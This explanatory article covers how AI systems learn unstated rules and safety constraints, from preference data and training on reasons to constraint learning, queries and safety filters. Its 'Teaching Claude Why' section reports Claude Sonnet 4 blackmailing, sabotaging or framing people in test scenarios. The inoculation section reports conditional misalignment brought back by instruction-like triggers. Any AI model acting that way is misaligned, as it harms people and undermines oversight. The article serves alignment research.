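*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of harmful examples during training and removed it afterwards. The models were much less misaligned in general than those trained without the instruction. The proposed explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, so training does less to change how the model behaves without it. Similarly, a garden visitor who sees a notice reading "lawn open today" can't infer the usual rule from people walking on the grass.

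Dubiński and colleagues found that models still learn a conditional rule under both remedies. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples became misaligned when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose. After inoculation, the training instruction brought back the bad behaviour, and so did other instructions of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The models had learned to associate the behaviour with the instruction's form as well as its content.

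### Principles extracted from choices

A developer can ask a language model to write down the rule behind a set of examples. The examples are usually preference data, in which people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train models on millions of these choices, but the data doesn't include the reasons for them.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) call the task inverse constitutional AI. In ordinary constitutional AI, a model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse task is to find a short list that would lead a model to make the choices people made. Their method works as follows:

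1. A language model looks at individual pairs of answers and suggests principles that would explain each choice, such as "prefer the answer that gives an example".
2. A program groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs. A principle can agree with a person's choice, contradict it or be irrelevant.
4. The principles that agree most often, relative to how often they contradict the choices, go on the list.
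5. A model receives the whole list and tries to reproduce the choices. The score is the share it gets right.

The scoring in the later steps is needed because ZendoWorld shows that a model's suggested rule often conflicts with the examples it is meant to explain. The final score needs to be compared with the score of the same model working without a list, because a model that already shares the annotators' tastes will reproduce most of their choices unaided.

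Even a high score doesn't show that people used the principle. Suppose an annotator always picks the more accurate of two answers, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 80 pairs out of 100. The principle "prefer the longer answer" then scores 80%, though the annotator never considered length. If the scoring model can't check every fact and identifies the more accurate answer in only 70 pairs, the principle the annotator actually used scores 70%, lower than the one about length.

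The 20 pairs where the longer answer was less accurate would expose the mistake, because the annotator chose the shorter answer in all of them. But someone has to think of accuracy before they can pick out those pairs, and some data sets may have none. A more reliable test is to change one property, for example by padding the shorter answer with harmless repetition, and ask the annotator again to see whether the choice changes.

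Later work tries to rely less on a model's first suggestions. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva and colleagues train a separate network to find the main ways in which paired answers differ, and use a language model only to describe those differences. They distinguish the preferences a data set could reveal from those the annotators express. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the choices can't show whether people care about politeness. The robot had the same problem with the road, because the person never had a reason to make the informative choice.

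A list of principles can be useful even when it is wrong about why annotators made their choices. It can still reproduce those choices on similar pairs, and a reader can notice that it rewards length and object. Training a new model on the list is risky because the model can make its answers longer without making them more accurate, which breaks the link between length and accuracy that made the principle work.

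### Examples compared with rules and reasons

In ICLWorld, the weaker models did better with a written rule than when they had to infer the rule from examples, but the strongest models did not. Each of those rules was short and governed a single task, whereas safety training has to cover situations that nobody has listed. For safety training, the best controlled evidence favours giving reasons.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples, whose sizes are measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

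| Training examples | Size | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Correct behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct behaviour, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Reasoned advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In every example in the second row, the assistant declined to do something very similar to what it was tempted to do in the tests, but the examples still had little effect. A refusal to sabotage a rival program fits the rule "don't sabotage", but it also fits "get on with the assigned task in stories like this one". Many of the responses without reasoning ignored the harmful option. An explanation of why sabotage would be wrong fits fewer rules, and the same explanation also applies to blackmail.

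The advice examples are the more striking result because their situations were so different from the tests, with the user facing the dilemma and the assistant only giving advice. The quality of the reasoning mattered most. In the final step of producing these examples, Claude rewrote each answer to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

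The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons. To obtain the reasoned responses, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The responses may therefore have shown better judgment as well as more explanation. The results were similar when every set had the same number of examples, so quantity isn't the cause.

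Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of this material dealt specifically with blackmail. Documents taught the content of the constitution better than question-and-answer examples did, but they found that combining principles and examples worked better than using either alone. Training only on situations that resembled the tests improved the test results but not behaviour in separate audits, so a developer could easily think a model had learned a broader rule than it had.

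OpenAI also puts more weight on principles than it used to. On 29 October 2026, it revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company dropped much of its detailed style guidance. It also added a section on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want.

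Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, models should infer unstated wishes, but there are limits on what they may do with the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec and is looking for training methods that would help.

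The Spec also contains worked examples. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations support the same answer. If honesty and care favour the same reply, a model can't learn from the example which should prevail when they conflict.

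## What should an agent do while the rule is still uncertain?

An agent usually has to act before it has narrowed the possible rules down to one. Suppose the robot in the garden has seen the person walk along the path once and must now take a parcel to the front door. It could be cautious and go only where it has seen the person go, or be permissive and go anywhere the evidence hasn't proved forbidden. It could also choose a route by considering both how likely each one is to break a rule and how much harm a violation would do.

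### Weighing a violation against a detour

The cautious robot takes the path. The permissive robot's choice depends on what it assumes about the person. If it assumes that the person always takes the best permitted route, one walk proves that something on the lawn is forbidden. If it allows for mistakes, as the maximum-entropy model does, no number of walks can prove this, so the robot crosses the lawn.

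Whether the robot should cross the lawn depends on how likely it is that the lawn is forbidden. With β = 1 and the road open, the person takes the path on 73.1% of walks if the lawn is forbidden and 11.4% if it isn't. One observed walk on the path therefore multiplies the odds that the lawn is forbidden by 6.4, which raises a probability of 50% to 86%. Crossing the lawn saves 2 steps. If a violation is as bad as H wasted steps, the expected harm of crossing is equivalent to 0.86H steps, so the robot should take the detour if H is more than about 2.3.

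Before seeing the walk, the robot should have crossed unless a violation was worse than 4 steps. After five walks, that threshold is 2.0 steps. So once the robot has seen one walk, further walks make little difference to the decision, and the harm of a violation matters much more.

The three approaches differ more if the gardener digs up the path, because only the cautious robot then refuses to consider the road. Suppose the errand is worth 20 steps, so a 7-step trip by the road leaves a gain of 13. A robot that started with a 10% probability that the road is forbidden, and raised it to 35% after seeing five walks, should go if a violation is no worse than losing 37 steps. A robot that started at 50% would now be at 83%, and its limit would be 16 steps. If a violation is as bad as losing 25 steps, the first robot should go and the second should stay at home, though both saw the same walks.

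Lindner and colleagues' convex safe set is an extreme form of the cautious approach. An agent that relies only on the set Chou and colleagues prove to be forbidden takes the permissive approach.

### Irreversible harm and missing hypotheses

The calculation treats a violation as a limited loss, after which the robot can carry on with its errands. Some harm can't be undone, and small risks of it add up. A robot that accepts a 0.1% chance of irreparable damage every day has a 31% chance of causing it within a year.

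The calculation also assumes that the true rule is among the robot's hypotheses. Suppose the actual rule is to keep off the lawn when it is wet, but the robot considers only "always forbidden" and "always allowed". If the robot sees the lawn being crossed on a dry day by somebody who never breaks rules, it becomes certain that crossing is always allowed, and it will cross when the lawn is wet.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) addresses both problems. In each round, the agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. It never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers. The paper assumes that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, rather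 than assuming a list of possible worlds.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case an agent must keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's tends to zero over time, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks.

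A speed limit is simple in the sense that it has a small VC dimension, but an opponent who picks each speed after seeing the agent's earlier choices can keep causing it to make mistakes. The guarantee therefore covers speed limits only if the speeds come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily on a narrow range. In every case, the agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as its mentor, so it will be careless if its mentor is.

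*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this work with a simple policy in which the agent acts if its current state is close to relevant states it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. A robot that had asked about the lawn only in dry weather would ask again after rain, as long as its description of the state included the weather.

### Choosing a level of confidence

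A designer may find it easier to say how sure the agent should be than to put a number on the harm of a violation. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes a required confidence level as an input. If the level is 90%, the learner looks for a constraint that has a 90% probability of being at least as strict as the true one.

A neural network compares each trajectory with every demonstration and adds up fractional counts of evidence for and against the trajectory being permitted. The counts define a Beta distribution over the trajectory's score, as in the variational method. At a confidence level λ, the learner uses the 1 − λ quantile, which is the value that the true score exceeds with probability λ. The table shows the result for invented counts that include no evidence against the trajectory.

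| Count in favour | Score at 50% confidence | Score at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

A higher confidence level lowers every score, which makes the constraint stricter. More evidence raises the scores, so the designer can also set a minimum reward. If the policy trained at the required confidence earns less than that minimum, the method reports that there are too few demonstrations, and the designer can collect more or accept a lower confidence.

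Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on the five simulated robots and two highway tasks from Liu and colleagues' benchmark. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% for every robot except the pendulum. On the walker, with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence in steps from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. At 80% confidence, the walker earned more reward with 300 demonstrations than with 100, and its violation rate stayed below 20% both times.

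These violation rates are a weak test of the confidence level, because an agent whose learned constraint is too loose might break the true rule on every run or on none, depending on which behaviour the reward favours. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a policy without violations. They also assume that demonstrators never make mistakes. The comparisons with every demonstration make the method slow, and the robot experiments took 80 hours on average.

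A low reward can also mislead the designer. Following the true rule may itself lower the reward, in which case more demonstrations won't help. If the missing evidence is about the road, the designer needs demonstrations of a different errand.

### When better evidence is worth its cost

Asking a question takes time, so it is worth doing only if the answer could change what the agent does. Suppose the path is closed, the road has a 35% chance of being forbidden, and a violation is as bad as 30 steps. Going by the road without asking is worth 13 − 0.35 × 30 = 2.5 steps on average. If the robot asks first, it goes only when the road is allowed, which is worth 0.65 × 13 = 8.5 steps on average. It should ask if asking takes less time than about 6 steps.

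With the path open, asking about the lawn is worth much less. The answer has a 14% chance of saving 2 steps per errand, or about 0.3 steps on average. Asking once would still be worthwhile if the robot had a hundred errands to run.

### Exploring to narrow the constraints

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) studies a learner that doesn't know how its environment works and can find out about a state only by going there. In each state it reaches, it sees where its own action leads and what the demonstrator would do.

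The learner tries to find all the minimal constraints that would explain the demonstrator's choices. These constraints block every action that would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's, and no other actions.

For each state and action, the learner calculates an upper limit on its error about the cost, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits. The paper proposes two ways to use this limit:

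- BEAR treats the limit as a reward, so the agent heads for wherever it is most uncertain.
- PCSE does the same but considers only policies that could still turn out to be the best permitted one. Their estimated cost must be close to the allowed threshold or below it, and their estimated reward must be high enough.

Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, BEAR needs at most this many samples:

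σ²SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²)

As before, S and A count the states and actions, ε is the allowed error, and σ grows when forbidden actions are only slightly better than the demonstrator's. For PCSE, the limit is the smaller of that figure and this one:

σ²(6ε′ + b)²SA / (a²ε²)

Here ε′ is the error after the previous round, b is the constraint's threshold, and a is the smallest cost advantage, which measures how clearly the costs separate bad actions from good ones. PCSE therefore gains most when that separation is wide and the threshold is tight.

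Both limits are very pessimistic. For a grid of 49 cells with eight moves, a discount factor of 0.7, rewards and costs of at most 1, a smallest reward difference of 0.1 and an allowed error of 0.1, the BEAR formula gives about 37 billion samples.

In tests on four small grids, PCSE needed fewer samples than five other exploration strategies, including random and maximum-entropy exploration. All six ended with similar performance. In two of the grids, the learned constraint never fully matched the true one, because some forbidden cells had no effect on the demonstrator's best route.

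The learner may break the rule while it explores, because BEAR places no limit on cost and PCSE relies on cost estimates that are poor at the start. Breaking the rule doesn't matter in a simulator, but it would in somebody's garden.

Research on safe exploration offers some protection. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) first computes the best policy for getting back, then explores only where the agent is likely enough to be able to return. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) have the agent expand a region it can certify as safe, then pursue reward inside it. But an agent may be able to return from a place it wasn't allowed to enter. If the lawn is off limits, the robot breaks the rule by walking on it, even if it can always walk back off.

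### Asking about the rule

An agent can ask whether an act is forbidden without committing it. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns a deterministic finite automaton from two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular sequence is correct. In an equivalence query, it proposes an automaton and asks whether that automaton captures the rule. If it doesn't, the teacher replies with a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton gets wrong.

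Suppose a robot that opens the garden gate must shut it before it finishes. Shutting a gate that is already shut does no harm. Following the version of the algorithm that Worrell (2017), in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries*, sets out for students, the learner proceeds like this:

1. It asks about doing nothing, which is correct, and about "open", which is not. The two need different states.
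2. It asks where each further action leads. "Shut" is correct, so it leads to the same state as doing nothing. "Open, open" is wrong, like "open", and "open, shut" is correct again.
3. Every action now leads to a state the learner already has, so it builds an automaton with two states and asks whether this is the whole rule. The teacher says yes.

That takes five membership queries and one equivalence query. Rules with more states can require a counterexample. Under the rule about drying off before recharging, the sequences "water", "drying" and "recharge" are each allowed alone, so the learner's first automaton has one state and accepts everything. The teacher replies with the counterexample "water, recharge". Recharging is allowed at the start but not after water, so the learner gives "water" its own state and from then on also tests each sequence with "recharge" added to the end. "Water,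 recharge" breaks the rule even with nothing added, so it leads to a third state. The learner has the full rule after 16 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

Worrell gives a limit of m²(1 + k) + m log n membership queries and m equivalence queries for a rule with m states and k symbols, where n is the length of the longest counterexample. For the drying rule, the limits are 39 membership queries and 3 equivalence queries. L* avoids the NP-hard search through a fixed set of labelled examples because the learner chooses its own examples.

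The learner needs both kinds of question. *Query learning of derived ω-tree languages in polynomial time* (2018) cites a proof by Angluin that no algorithm can learn all such rules in polynomial time from either kind alone. The paper also concedes that equivalence queries may be unrealistic, since few people could look at an automaton and say whether it captures a rule they follow by habit. The learner can instead test its automaton on random labelled examples, but then it learns the rule only approximately, as in the speed-limit example.

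In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) considers several other kinds of question, including subset queries, in which the learner asks whether the true rule permits everything that its own rule permits. A yes is enough for an agent that only has to avoid violations, even if its own rule is too strict.

L* takes every answer as true, so one mistake by the teacher can give it the wrong automaton. Its membership queries also include sequences that people may never have thought about, such as opening a gate twice. To spare people these queries, *L∗LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) has a language model answer them and combines the answers with demonstrations. The paper found that this needed much less data than demonstrations alone. However, a language model's bias towards familiar rules could affect its answers.

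### Turning warnings into written rules

In some settings nobody can answer questions in advance, but a person or a monitoring program can tell when something has gone wrong. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, presents EPO-Safe, in which a language model works out a rule from such warnings. The model's weights stay fixed, and everything it learns goes into a short written list of rules:

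1. The model reads the current rules and plans a complete sequence of actions. It makes three attempts at the task.
2. After each attempt, it sees its reward and which steps were dangerous. The warning is a single bit per step, with no reason given.
3. It compares the attempts, forms a hypothesis about the danger, and rewrites the list, which may have up to ten rules. The next round starts from this list.

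Gallego tested three rounds of this on five small grids where the visible reward can differ from a hidden score that also includes safety. One comparison agent revised its rules using only the reward, and another never revised them. The table gives the median hidden score in the last round across three runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Hidden rule | With warnings | Reward only | No revision |
|---|---|---|---|
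| Don't push a box into a corner | 43 | 35 | 38 |
| Don't disable the off switch | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Keep off a tile, even when unobserved | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Go round the track clockwise | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Avoid an item that scrambles later actions | 44 | 44 | −4 |

With warnings, the median number of dangerous steps in the last round was zero on every grid. The agent was less reliable on the third grid, where its score ranged from 17 to 41. In five office-style tasks, such as migrating a database without overwriting it, the agent received no warnings in the last round with either Claude or Gemini 3 Flash.

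On the track, the reward-only agent started with the safe policy, but its own reasoning led it to abandon that policy within two rounds. The comparison put this agent at a greater disadvantage than a lack of warnings alone would have, because after every attempt its prompt stated that there had been no warnings, even when it had done something dangerous.

People can read and correct the written rules, which is an advantage over a constraint stored in a neural network. The rules can also express things that a list of forbidden cells can't, such as the model's rule that entering the box's cell was dangerous from the north but safe from the west. This is correct on that map, but on another map a push from the west might jam the box in a corner. For the off switch, the model learned to avoid cell B, but that rule doesn't cover other off switches.

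Gallego also added false alarms. When half of the harmless steps triggered a warning, the hidden score fell by 15% on average, but by 59% on the grid with the unobserved tile. He didn't test missed warnings, which he expects to be worse because a missed warning gives the model no signal.

The main risk is that the agent must take a dangerous action before anyone can warn it. In the database task, the agent gets its first warning after it has overwritten the data, so the method should be used in a simulator or on a system with a backup.

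Yue and colleagues' method would never settle whether the garden road is allowed, because taking it earns less than taking the path. To learn from warnings, the robot would have to walk on the road and see whether anybody objected. A membership query would settle the question immediately if the owner was at home and answered correctly.

### Enforcing a learned constraint

Once the agent has a constraint it trusts enough, something has to stop it from taking actions that would break it. One option is a control barrier function B, which gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. An action u is acceptable in state x if it satisfies:

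rate of change of B(x) under u ≥ −αB(x)

Because the constant α is positive, B may fall, but only more slowly as the agent nears the edge. Suppose B is the distance to an obstacle in metres and α is 1 per second. A robot 2 m away may approach at up to 2 m/s, one 0.5 m away at up to 0.5 m/s, and one at the edge may not approach at all.

A safety filter checks this condition while the agent runs and replaces any action that fails it with the closest one that passes. If the robot's controller always drives at 1 m/s, the filter changes nothing until the robot is 1 m from the obstacle.

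A learned constraint can't do this job directly, because it only classifies states as safe or unsafe. A barrier function also has to ensure that every safe state has an acceptable action. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, published in October 2025, trains one neural network to represent the constraint and uses it to label simulated states. A second network then learns a barrier function from the labels. Training penalises the barrier function when it is negative in safe states, is positive in unsafe ones, or falls too fast during safe moves.

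The table compares this filter with one trained on the true labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. Each entry gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision or other failure, then the percentage that reached the goal.

| Simulated system | ROCBF | Learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot passing a round obstacle | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
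| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at constant speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

With the round obstacle, ROCBF was so cautious that the robot never collided but seldom arrived. With the car and the quadrotor, it didn't even prevent collisions. One likely reason is that neither can stop. The car always moves at the same speed, so it can't wait the way the cautious robot in the garden can wait at the gate.

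The learned constraint worked much better, though on the quadrotor it led to about eleven times as many collisions as using the true labels did. Part of the gap came from training the barrier function only once, at the end. Retraining it in every round took 25% longer and reduced collisions from 17.1% to 9.3%. Because both networks are approximations, the filter can't guarantee safety, and it also enforces any mistakes in the learned constraint.

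The filter also depends on a threshold, the constraint network's score above which a state counts as unsafe. The researchers used values from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on the system, and found that a poor choice could make the filter much worse. They suggest trying a range of values on validation data. Someone must then recognise the failures in the validation runs, even if nobody could write down the rule beforehand.
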